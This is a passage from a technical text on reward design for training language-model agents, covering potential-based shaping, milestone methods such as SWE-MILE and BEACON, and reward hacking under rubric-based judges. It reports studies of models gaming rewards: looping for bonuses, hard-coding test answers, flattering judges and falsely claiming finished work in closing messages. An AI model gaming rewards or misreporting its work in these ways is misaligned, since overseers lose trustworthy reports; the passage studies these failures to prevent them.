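The type of check may explain much of the difference. In Li and colleagues' problems, the tests run the same program on different inputs, so a program with the wrong method can pass most of them. The checks in *T1* cover individual requirements of a longer task, so passing another one is more likely to mean that the agent has finished work it won't have to redo. In the office task, for example, the correct export is still useful if the agent never sends the email, but a brute-force program may need a complete rewrite.

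The choice also depends on how often the model succeeds. After training, the models in the study's main comparison solved about 77 per cent of the training problems in at least one attempt, so a binary reward would have given them many correct programs to learn from. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, say that complete successes on their training tasks were at first too rare to provide a useful signal.

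The amount of training may also matter. Li and colleagues used about 786,000 attempts per run, while the best result in *T1* came after about 56,000. If partial credit mainly speeds up early learning, it could clearly help in a short run but not at all in a long one. Faster early learning would still be valuable for agents, because each update in *T1* took about an hour.

A critic is less convincing as the whole explanation. It can assign different amounts of credit to actions within an attempt, but it doesn't change which of two finished attempts gets the higher reward. A brute-force program that scores 0.84 would still get a higher reward than a nearly correct one that scores 0.30. Better predictions also aren't enough on their own. In the experiments with the 27-billion-parameter model, training the critic faster improved its predictions but left the agent's reward flat.

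The most useful next experiment would be to repeat the final *T1* run with a binary reward and everything else unchanged. Its tasks already report both the overall result and the individual checks. Li and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to agents working on larger software projects.

Until someone runs that comparison, a binary reward is the better default when most groups contain at least one complete success. When successes are rare, it makes sense to start with partial credit for separate requirements plus a reward for completing the task. The designer can then switch to a binary reward once complete successes become common. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, starting with the test fraction and switching later did not lower the final results. Whichever reward is used, the designer should keep the version of the model with the highest completion rate on held-out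 tests, because the average training reward can level off while the model is still improving.

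## Rewarding milestones while the agent is still working

Test fractions, check counts and binary rewards are all given once, after the agent's last action. In *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an agent trained to repair software with only a final reward ended up taking about 115 turns per task. A binary reward carries at most one bit of information about an attempt, however many actions the agent took, so it is poor evidence of which actions helped.

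Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action contributed to the result. GRPO avoids it by giving every action in an attempt the same advantage. If the agent finds the fault but then repairs it incorrectly, training makes both actions less likely. If the agent succeeds after a pointless detour, training also makes the detour more likely.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, measured this effect in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. They compared attempts in which the agent took the same action in the same situation. At the peak, more than 40 per cent of these repeated actions had a positive advantage in one attempt and a negative one in another. After the opposing updates cancelled out, less than 20 per cent of the signal remained. Some cancellation is legitimate, since a good action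 can precede either success or failure. The average over enough attempts still reflects the action's value, but the algorithm needs many more attempts to find that average.

One alternative is to reward milestones, which are observable steps forward during an attempt, such as reaching a checkpoint or passing another test.

### Bonuses that pay for going in circles

The simplest scheme gives the agent a bonus for each milestone, and researchers found its main weakness early. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They first rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, as they explain in a passage quoted in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50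 metres.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. On average, it scored 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race.

The office task has the same weakness, because an agent that has reached four of the five checkpoints could then move last month's copy in and out of the archive.

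| Action | Checkpoint score afterwards | Bonus for each milestone | Change in checkpoint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archives the copy | 1.0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Moves it back | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Archives it again | 1.0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Moves it back again | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Total | | +0.4 | 0 |

The bonuses grow with every loop. Rewarding each checkpoint only once would stop this, but the agent would still keep the reward after undoing the work, as with historical credit in evaluation. Rewarding the change in the score, as in the last column, solves both problems.

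### Paying for the change in progress

This method is called potential-based shaping. Shaping means adding rewards along the way to guide learning, and the potential is a number that measures progress in the current state. After each action, the agent receives

payment = γ × (potential after the action) − (potential before it),

where γ, the discount factor, is the amount by which the algorithm multiplies a reward for each step of delay. If γ is 1, the payments over N actions are

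(P₁ − P₀) + (P₂ − P₁) + … + (P_N − P_{N−1}) = P_N − P₀.

In the sum, every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. A loop starts and ends at the same potential, so the agent gains no reward from it. If γ is below 1 and the potential is positive, the agent loses a little reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that added rewards of this form leave the best policy unchanged. The proof, which Klassen sets out, shows that shaping lowers the long-run value of every action available in a state by the same amount, the potential of that state, so the best action remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling the original, can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

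The guarantee requires the potential to depend only on the state, which can include a record of what the agent has already seen. The milestone reward must be the exact difference, with the same γ that the algorithm uses for other rewards. The potential must be zero wherever an attempt ends.

### Setting the final potential to zero

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, explains why the final state matters. With discounting, an attempt of N steps receives the following in total:

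sum of payments = γᴺ × (final potential) − (starting potential).

The final potential can favour one policy over another because it depends on where the agent stops, whereas the starting potential is the same for every attempt at a task. In Grześ's example, the agent starts at a potential of 0 and chooses between two endings. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward but a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, the shaped totals are 110 and 1,000, so the agent learns to prefer the ending with no reward.

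If the potential is the checkpoint score, this final term is simply partial credit. The near miss stops at 0.8, and its payments add up to 0.8 however it got there. Combined with a binary reward of 1 for completion, this gives exactly twice The Agent Company's score and creates the same incentives. Recall the shallow attempt that always earns 0.8 of the points, and suppose the full attempt succeeds 10 per cent of the time and otherwise earns 0.3. The expected rewards are

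shallow attempt = 0.80;

full attempt = 0.1 × (1 + 1) + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.47.

Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero in the state where the attempt stops, even if only a step limit stopped it. On its last action, the near miss then loses the 0.8 it had gained. The expected rewards become 0 for the shallow attempt and 0.1 for the full one, the same as with the binary reward alone.

But this also removes the partial credit. Every attempt's payments now add up to zero, so an algorithm that uses only the total, such as standard GRPO, still learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. The payments can help only if the algorithm evaluates individual actions. From any point onwards, they add up to minus the potential at that point, so what follows is worth

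final reward − current potential.

This is the same calculation as in *T1*, but with the designer's progress measure in place of the critic's prediction. A designer therefore has to choose between preserving the best policy and giving lasting credit for unfinished work. Two recent methods give lasting credit.

### Measuring progress during a software repair

SWE-MILE combines two potentials for repair tasks. The first measures how much of the relevant code the agent has found. The relevant files come from the dataset's annotations or from the developers' own fix. Each file scores 0 if the agent hasn't come across it, 0.2 if its path has appeared in search results and 1 if the agent has seen its contents. The potential is the average of these scores. A file keeps its highest score, so opening it again earns nothing. Failed commands also earn nothing.

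The second potential measures test results:

test potential = (fraction of target tests passing) − 0.1 × (1 if any regression test fails, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (fraction of regression tests failing).

The flat penalty of 0.1 ensures that a single regression has a noticeable effect even in a large test suite. In the invoice program with 500 regression tests, breaking one lowers the potential by 0.101, whereas the proportional term alone would lower it by 0.001. However, the flat penalty applies only once, so each further regression lowers the potential by only 0.001. Passing the last of the five target tests adds 0.2, so an edit that does this while breaking 99 regression tests still raises the potential slightly, although the final binary reward for such a repair is zero.

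The overall potential is 0.05 times the file potential plus 0.2 times the test potential, and each action earns the change it causes. An edit that makes one of five target tests pass therefore earns 0.04. Earlier actions may have made that edit possible, so they receive a smaller share:

credit for an action = its own payment + 0.2 × (later payments, each multiplied by 0.9 for every step of delay).

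A search immediately before the edit gets 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.04, or about 0.007. Badly formatted tool calls also get a small penalty. The algorithm adds the resulting credit to an RLOO advantage based on the final outcome.

This credit is small, so it matters most when successes are rare. Cui and colleagues make 16 attempts per task. If one succeeds, every action in the other 15 has an outcome advantage of −0.067. If an edit in one of these failed attempts passes two of the five target tests, it earns 0.08, which outweighs the −0.067, so training makes the edit more likely. If eight attempts succeed, the outcome advantage in a failed attempt is −0.53, and training makes the same edit less likely.

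### Running the tests in parallel

Measuring the test potential requires running the tests after every edit, which would slow training if the agent had to wait. Cui and colleagues therefore give each attempt a second, isolated copy of the repository. Whenever an action changes the code, the system repeats that action in the copy and runs the tests there while the agent keeps working.

Each repair attempt needed about four extra test runs on average, and each run took around seven seconds. The runs overlapped with the agent's work, so they added only about two seconds to an attempt in which the model spent more than five minutes generating text.

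The method is harder to apply when tests are slow. On tasks that involved building a whole repository, each attempt needed around 27 test runs, and each run took about five minutes. Even with four copies working in parallel, the tests were finished by the time the agent stopped in only 35 per cent of attempts. The method also requires a repeated action to give the same result. Code in a sandbox usually does this, but a live website may respond differently the second time.

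### Results on SWE-bench

Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 1,952 Python repair tasks. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 human-checked repair tasks, and on 731 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The table shows success rates averaged over four attempts per task.

| Training | Verified | Turns | Pro | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 80 | 30.8% | 86 |
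| Outcome reward only, GRPO | 58.2% | 114 | 33.9% | 112 |
| Outcome reward only, RLOO | 59.4% | 116 | 34.7% | 116 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 82 | 39.3% | 78 |
| SWE-MILE without file potential | 62.0% | 87 | 38.0% | 88 |
| SWE-MILE without test potential | 60.7% | 96 | 35.8% | 96 |
| SWE-MILE without credit for earlier steps | 61.4% | 94 | 38.3% | 89 |

SWE-MILE beats GRPO by more than five points on both benchmarks, but part of that gain comes from using RLOO. Compared with RLOO without milestones, which is a fairer baseline, the gains are 4.4 and 4.6 points, though the two runs also differed slightly in how they rewarded repairs that succeeded but ran out of turns. The test potential contributes more than the file potential, as expected, because it is a measure closer to the goal.

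SWE-MILE's milestones also kept the agent's attempts close to their original length, while training on outcomes alone lengthened them by about 30 turns or more. The agent trained with milestones also solved more tasks.

On repair tasks, the training system discards any group whose final outcomes are all the same, including groups in which every attempt failed, and may try the task again later. These gains therefore come from groups that already contained a success, where the milestones helped the algorithm distinguish useful actions from useless ones.

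The absolute scores may be slightly high, because each comes from the best of several versions of the model saved during training. Larger weights on the potentials made results worse, particularly for the test potential. Cui and colleagues suggest that strong milestone rewards may suppress exploration.

### Where clipping breaks the cancellation

Cui and colleagues write that rewards based on potential differences "naturally prevent reward hacking", such as rereading a file or breaking code in order to repair it. On repair tasks, their formula does remove the incentive for both, because breaking one regression test subtracts exactly as much reward as repairing it adds, and rereading a file adds none.

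Even with loops cancelled, an agent could raise the progress measure without making real progress. The file potential has no penalty for opening irrelevant files, so an agent could maximise it by printing the whole repository. A program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers would raise the test potential just as a real repair would. The experiments did not measure how often agents found such exploits.

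The claim is weaker still for building whole repositories. These tasks can have thousands of tests, so a single test would barely change the test fraction. SWE-MILE therefore uses the number of tests passed as the potential and drops the file potential. To keep one large change from dominating training, it clips each step's payment:

payment = 0.1 × (change in tests passed, limited to between −6 and +3).

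A clipped change in score is no longer a difference in potential, so the rewards may not sum to zero when the agent returns to an earlier state. Suppose the agent breaks twelve passing tests with one edit and repairs them three at a time. If clipping reduces the penalty for the break but not the rewards for the repairs, the agent gains reward overall even though no more tests pass than before.

| Action | Change in tests passed | After clipping | Including credit from later steps |
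|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks twelve tests | −12 | −6 | −4.14 |
| Repairs three | +3 | +3 | +4.46 |
| Repairs three | +3 | +3 | +4.03 |
| Repairs three | +3 | +3 | +3.54 |
| Repairs three | +3 | +3 | +3.00 |
| Total | 0 | +6 | |

The program ends up unchanged, but the rewards add up to +6 before scaling, or +0.6 after. This follows from the formula, and nobody has reported an agent doing it.

Training is unlikely to encourage this loop directly, because SWE-MILE evaluates each action separately. The breaking edit has a credit of −4.14 in the table, and no number of later repairs could make it positive. At +3 per step, the later rewards can add at most 0.2 × 3 × 9 = 5.4, which is less than the penalty of 6. But the action just before the break gets a credit of about +0.59, because the rewards for later repairs outweigh the clipped penalty, so training slightly favours the step that led to the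 damage.

Clipping also favors small edits over large ones. An edit that makes 30 tests pass earns +3, while ten edits that each make three tests pass earn +30 in total. An agent that could write a module in one edit would therefore earn more by adding it in pieces. Clipping can also penalize honest mistakes too heavily. If a typo in a shared file breaks 100 tests and the next edit fixes them all, the agent loses 6 and regains only 3, a net loss of 3.

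SWE-MILE narrows these gaps by treating consecutive edits to the same files as one edit, but this saved only about three test runs per attempt. A designer could avoid the problem by dividing every change in score by one fixed number for the task, such as the largest gain expected in a single step. This limits the scale without affecting the cancellation, but it makes small gains count for less.

SWE-MILE raised a larger model's score from 48.4 to 54.7 on Doc2Repo and from 25.7 to 33.1 on NL2Repo-Bench, both whole-repository benchmarks. GRPO reached 51.3 on Doc2Repo and 28.0 on NL2Repo-Bench. Clipping evidently didn't prevent learning, but there was no run without it, so we can't tell whether it helped.

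### Comparing attempts that reached the same milestone

Wang and colleagues take a different approach in their method, BEACON. A detector watches for milestones, such as the agent picking up the right object, and divides each attempt into segments that end at one. Every action in a completed segment earns

reward = milestone reward × 0.95^(steps remaining until the milestone),

and actions after the last milestone earn nothing. BEACON then compares each action with the average reward per step in the same segment, using only attempts that reached that milestone. A failure later in the task therefore can't count against an earlier segment. Finally, it adds the usual GRPO advantage for completing the whole task.

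Suppose the milestone reward is 1, and one attempt reaches the first milestone in three steps while another takes ten. Their average rewards per step are 0.95 and 0.80, and the baseline is the mean of the two, about 0.88. All three steps of the fast attempt score above the baseline, but only the last three of the slow attempt do. The comparison has to be per step because total reward would favor the slow attempt, which collects 8.0 compared with 2.9 for the fast one.

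With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, BEACON completed 91.4 per cent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 72.8 per cent for GRPO. In ScienceWorld, where agents carry out virtual experiments, it raised the completion rate from 21.1 to 45.3 per cent. BEACON also learns from groups in which every attempt failed, which SWE-MILE does not do on repairs. The share of attempts that gave a useful signal rose from 23.7 to 82.0 per cent.

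The largest gain was on long ALFWorld tasks, from 53.5 to 92.9 per cent. Long tasks are those whose shortest solution takes more than seven steps, and attempts stop after 30. The results for this group are identical to those for a single type of chore, which involves two objects. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 128 test attempts, across six types of chore, and one random seed. The gain is also weak evidence about tasks with hundreds of actions.

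Experiments that removed or changed parts of BEACON show how much it depends on its milestones. The table includes results for WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| BEACON | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| Half the milestones missing | 82.8% | 68.3% |
| Random points instead of milestones | 74.2% | 57.6% |
| Reward only for the action that reaches a milestone | 81.2% | 62.1% |
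| Equal reward for every action in a segment | 71.8% | 64.1% |
| No advantage for completing the task | 23.4% | 67.9% |

On ALFWorld, BEACON lost about half its lead over GRPO when half the milestones were missing, and almost all of it when the milestones were random. When BEACON was trained without the advantage for completing the task, the ALFWorld agent did far worse than one trained with GRPO. Wang and colleagues explain that milestone rewards alone can reinforce actions that reach a milestone but lead to failure later. The same change did much less harm on WebShop, where reaching milestones is more closely tied to buying the right product.

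BEACON never takes back credit when the agent undoes a milestone, because its rewards are not potential differences. If the detector counted every pickup of the same object as a milestone, the agent would earn credit again each time it put the object down and picked it back up. A designer therefore has to make sure the detector recognises repeats.

Someone also has to build a milestone detector for each environment. ALFWorld's looks for certain phrases in the environment's replies, WebShop's tracks which page the agent is on, and ScienceWorld reports subgoals itself. The method assumes that how an agent reaches a milestone hardly affects the rest of the task. That is reasonable for picking up a cup, but not for sending an email with a new export attached. An agent that exported every invoice would still reach that milestone, probably sooner than one that exported only the right ones, so BEACON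 would favour its actions in that segment. To prevent this, the milestone would have to require the right invoices as well.

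## Training on rubric scores without teaching the model to please the judge

A milestone detector cannot check whether the covering email in the office task explains the late invoices clearly. To train an agent on work like that, a designer can use the rubric score as the reward. This score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. The training algorithm receives only the judge's verdicts, so it reinforces whatever makes a yes more likely, whether or not it improves the work.

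Even a small bias in the judge can matter, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which magnifies small differences. If four attempts at the email all deserve 0.40, but the judge gives one of them 0.45 because it ends by claiming to cover every late invoice, that attempt gets the same advantage as it would with a score of 0.90.

### A weak judge and a strong one

Besides the weak-judge run on medical questions described earlier, Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with a stronger judge and on science questions. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

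The table compares each judge with the panel's majority verdict on answers from before training.

| Subject | Judge | Agrees with panel | Wrongly credits | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Each row adds up to 100 per cent, apart from rounding, so the errors are shares of all criteria. A judge wrongly credits a higher share of the unmet criteria, and that share determines how much it inflates the scores of unfinished work. The panel gave the untrained model about 25 per cent in medicine and 30 per cent in science. If these scores roughly match the share of criteria met, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 14 per cent of the unmet criteria in medicine and 28 per cent in science.

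To follow the errors during training, the researchers looked every 25 steps at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. They define

exploitation rate = (weight of new credit that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all new credit).

If the judge newly credits criteria worth 20 points and all three panel models reject criteria worth 13 of those points, the rate is 65 per cent. Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise under the weak judge in medicine, so the effect isn't limited to small models.

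The rise in the rate is better evidence of reward hacking than its level. A judge whose verdicts vary will newly credit some criteria by chance, which may be why the rate was already 39 per cent at the first check. The rate can also rise because the model has stopped making real progress, since fewer of the new credits are then deserved. But the weak-judge model did get worse after step 200 on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Its score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 per cent by that step, then fell to 27.7 per cent by step 450, when the strong-judge model scored 31.6 per cent.

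GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits during training as GPT-OSS-120B, but an ordinary accuracy test would have made the two judges look much closer. On answers graded by human experts, GPT-4o-mini had an F1, averaged over met and unmet criteria, of 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-OSS-120B had 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel's members.

### Three kinds of false credit

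Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the training judge was wrong in each of 53,447 cases, then sorted the descriptions into three groups. The examples below use the office email to illustrate these groups.

| Kind of false credit | Share | Criterion | What the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met criterion | 36.0% | The email lists every late invoice and gives a reason for each | A complete list with no reasons |
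| Unstated content | 34.6% | The email says why the largest invoice is late | A remark that the customer queried the invoice, from which the judge infers the reason |
| Imprecise match | 29.4% | The email gives the total owed on late invoices | The total owed on all unpaid invoices |

The proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges, so the strong judge made the same kinds of mistake as the weaker one, but less often. Splitting compound criteria, as recommended earlier for evaluation, should remove many errors of the first kind. To reduce the other two kinds, rubric writers can specify in each criterion exactly what the work must state and name a near alternative that doesn't count.

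### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

A judge that applies the rubric correctly can still reward the wrong thing. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge against those from the untrained model. The panel models chose the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when they had the rubric, but chose the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they did not. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

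| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics put 90.2 per cent of their weight on things an answer should include, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and only 8.6 per cent on errors and other things it should avoid. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The share of weight they earned for including the listed content rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share they earned for avoiding faults fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent.

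The ratings may exaggerate the loss of accuracy. The panel had to count false claims, and its correctness rating was tied to that count. As answers to a question included more of the required content, they tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. Much of the fall in correctness could therefore come from length alone. But a patient who reads the longer answer still sees more false statements and has to find the useful ones among them.

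Training with a different balance of criteria would show whether the rubrics caused the decline, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not try it. Writing criteria for what the work must avoid still makes sense. In the office task, a criterion could forbid reasons that the customer notes don't support. As in PPT-Eval's formula, the score should drop if the work breaks such a rule and stay the same otherwise.

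### Planting flattery and self-praise in a judge

Ordinary judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model has learned to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting one bias at a time. In their test environment, CHERRL, the reward is

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the favoured feature, otherwise 0).

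The favoured feature was particular words, a fixed format, a warm tone with blessings or reassuring closing phrases, or self-praise, such as a closing claim that the answer meets every need. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical conversations from HealthBench and instruction-following tasks from the VerInstruct dataset. They defined the start of exploitation as the step when the reward had diverged from the plain rubric score and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

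| Training data | Planted bias | Exploitation began | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | None | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Warm tone | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | Step 460 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Fixed format | Never | – |
| VerInstruct | None | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | Step 116 | 27.3 |
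| VerInstruct | Fixed format | Step 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | Step 478 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Warm tone | Never | – |

The first five rows show scores on HealthBench, and the rest show scores on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. Before training, the model scored 42.8 on HealthBench and 31.7 on IFBench. Self-praise hurt both scores the most, leaving them well below those starting values.

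Self-praise was also the last bias the model exploited. In the first 60 steps, the odds of a successful answer containing self-praise were only about half those of an unsuccessful one, so learning to do the task at first discouraged self-praise. The words and warm tone that the model exploited early were about equally common in good and bad answers. With only six cases, this pattern is suggestive at best. Still, a trial run of 400 steps would not have revealed the most harmful bias, because the model began exploiting it later than that.

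The two biases that the model never exploited may not be safe either. Wang and colleagues suggest that the favoured features were too rare in those tasks for the model to discover them in the time available. On the other hand, a real judge is unlikely to add half a point for self-praise every time, so exploitation may start later or not at all.

An agent can also praise itself in its closing message, for example by writing "Report sent and old copy archived" when the copy is still in its old folder. This is one more reason to hide the closing message from the judge for most criteria.

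### Deciding when to stop training

The training reward doesn't show when to stop training. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, it peaked at or just before the last checkpoint. Under the weak judge, however, the panel's score had peaked much earlier. Having a panel grade every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers devised a signal that needs no judge.

They put the rubric in the model's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. Then they measure how probable the same model finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

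gap = (average log-probability per token without the rubric) − (average log-probability per token with it).

If the averages are −1.5 and −1.2, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means the model has learned to answer as if it could see the rubric. In each run, the gap closely tracked the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and came closest to zero within 100 steps of that score's peak. In medicine under the weak judge, stopping at that point lowered the panel's score by at most 0.13 per cent across three model sizes, while stopping at the highest training reward lowered it by 0.45 to 1.81 per cent.

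The signal can't detect a bad rubric, because it uses an answer written to satisfy that rubric as its standard. In medicine, with the strong judge, the signal kept improving until near the end of training, but the panel preferred the untrained model when grading without the rubric.

This experiment also suggests that putting the rubric in the prompt can provide some of the benefits of training with much less compute. With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained medical model scored 75 per cent with the panel. Without the rubric, it never scored above 38 per cent when trained under the weak judge. A designer who can tell the agent what the work requires should do that before trying to train the agent to meet those requirements.

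Wang and colleagues built a different warning system, an agent that compares answers from early and late in training to find behavior that is becoming more common. It has access to the total reward but not the planted bonus. Across the six runs with exploitation, its best version identified when the exploitation began to within 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that judged samples from each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six runs.

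### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to discourage shortcuts by removing a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step. All attempts at the same question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. A habit that satisfies only one criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary, raises the reward only when that criterion is in use.

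The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, graded the trained models' answers to questions from HealthBench-Hard or ResearchQA. The table shows the average score Sonnet gave over steps 400 to 600 and, for comparison, the best score at any point in the run without dropout.

| Model and subject | No dropout | Drop 30% | Drop 50% | Best point without dropout |
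|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. With half the criteria dropped, the 8B science model lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. In every row, stopping the ordinary run at its best point beats continuing with dropout, and on science the difference is at least ten points. Picking the highest of about 30 evaluations inflates the best-point scores slightly, but far too little to explain a gap that large. Dropout is therefore more useful as a safeguard when the best stopping point can't be identified.

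The gains in medicine are also uncertain because almost every figure comes from a single run. When the researchers ran the 4B medical model twice with half the criteria dropped, one run scored 26.2, the figure in the table, but the other scored 23.1, no better than training without dropout. The 8B model's gains of six to seven points in science are more convincing.

The right share to drop is also uncertain. In medicine, with the 8B model, dropping 20 to 50 per cent raised the score by 0.4 to 2.0 points, while dropping 60 per cent lowered it slightly. POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria on which attempts differed most, scored 27.0, worse than leaving the reward unchanged. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

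If a rubric contains near-duplicate criteria, dropping one can leave another that rewards the same habit. When three equivalent criteria each have a 50 per cent chance of being dropped independently, all three are dropped together only 12.5 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than dropping them separately in the six comparisons they report. But the 2.8-point gain comes from one of two pairs of runs, and in the other pair the block version scored 1.1 points lower.

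A designer shouldn't apply dropout to every criterion. If dropout removes the rule against sending invoices outside the company for a step, an agent that leaks them isn't penalized. Such rules belong in a gate that is always active.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Some gaps in a rubric are easy to find in advance. For example, *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric that requires only that the answer name the capital of France. An answer that names Paris and then places it in Asia gets full marks.

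RubricArmor automatically searches for flawed answers that earn full marks. One model writes a response that should meet every criterion but contains a serious defect. If the judge gives it full marks and another model confirms the defect, a third model revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The cycle runs for at most seven rounds.

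To test the rubrics, the researchers used pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Repaired rubrics ranked the pairs correctly 77.09 per cent of the time on average, compared with 73.97 for the best earlier method and 70.11 for rubrics written in one go. Accuracy fell to 71.69 per cent when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad answer. The number of criteria barely grew, so the improvement came mostly from making them more precise.

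The researchers then trained three small models on rubrics from each method. RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure, but its lead over the next best method was never more than about 1.6 points. The researchers did not track false credit during training, and they describe their evidence on reward hacking as indirect. That evidence is RubricArmor's lead in tests that correct for the length and formatting of answers.

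A designer could easily do the same exercise by hand for the office task by writing an email that lists every late invoice with the right reason but also attaches the customers' bank details. If the email gets full marks, the rubric needs another rule.

### From written answers to agents

Most of this evidence comes from models that write a single answer to a single prompt. They had no tools, changed no files and could not stop halfway through a task. The basic problem also applies to agents, because their reward depends on the judge's verdicts too, but the error rates and timing may differ. An agent's trajectory is much longer than a medical answer, and Peng and colleagues found in their tests that judges were less accurate on long coding trajectories. But a verifier can check much of an agent's work, which leaves less for the judge to decide.

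Agents can also perform actions just to satisfy the judge. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that rewards repeated attempts to fix and retest a program. An agent can meet it by running the same test command several times without fixing anything. The remedy is a set of programs that subtract reward when they find repeated or empty commands. These programs never add reward, so the agent can't gain any by exploiting them.

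*TRCA* (2026) addresses a related fault in methods that grade each step, which can credit the same criterion repeatedly. It adds a reward for criteria that the agent meets for the first time.

Methods for training agents and search-based models disagree about how much rubric credit a failed attempt should get.

- *LongTraceRL* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about long documents, gives rubric credit only to correct answers. When wrong answers could earn it too, the total reward rose but the average benchmark score fell from 59.0 to 57.1. The model had begun to list plausible names from the text.
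- *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, gives any attempt that runs out of space a fixed −0.5 and doesn't grade it. That avoids judging incomplete evidence, but a near miss scores the same as an attempt that achieved nothing.
- Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, give failed software repairs some credit but keep them below every success.

In *SWE-TRACE*, a model writes a rubric for each repair, covering the files the agent should find, the kind of edit it should make and whether it wastes steps. A second model scores the whole trajectory from 0 to 1. For a constant γ between 0.5 and 1, the reward is

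failed repair = (1 − γ) × rubric score;

successful repair = γ + (1 − γ) × rubric score.

If γ is 0.6, a failed repair earns at most 0.4 and a successful one at least 0.6, so even the highest judge score can't lift a failure above a success.

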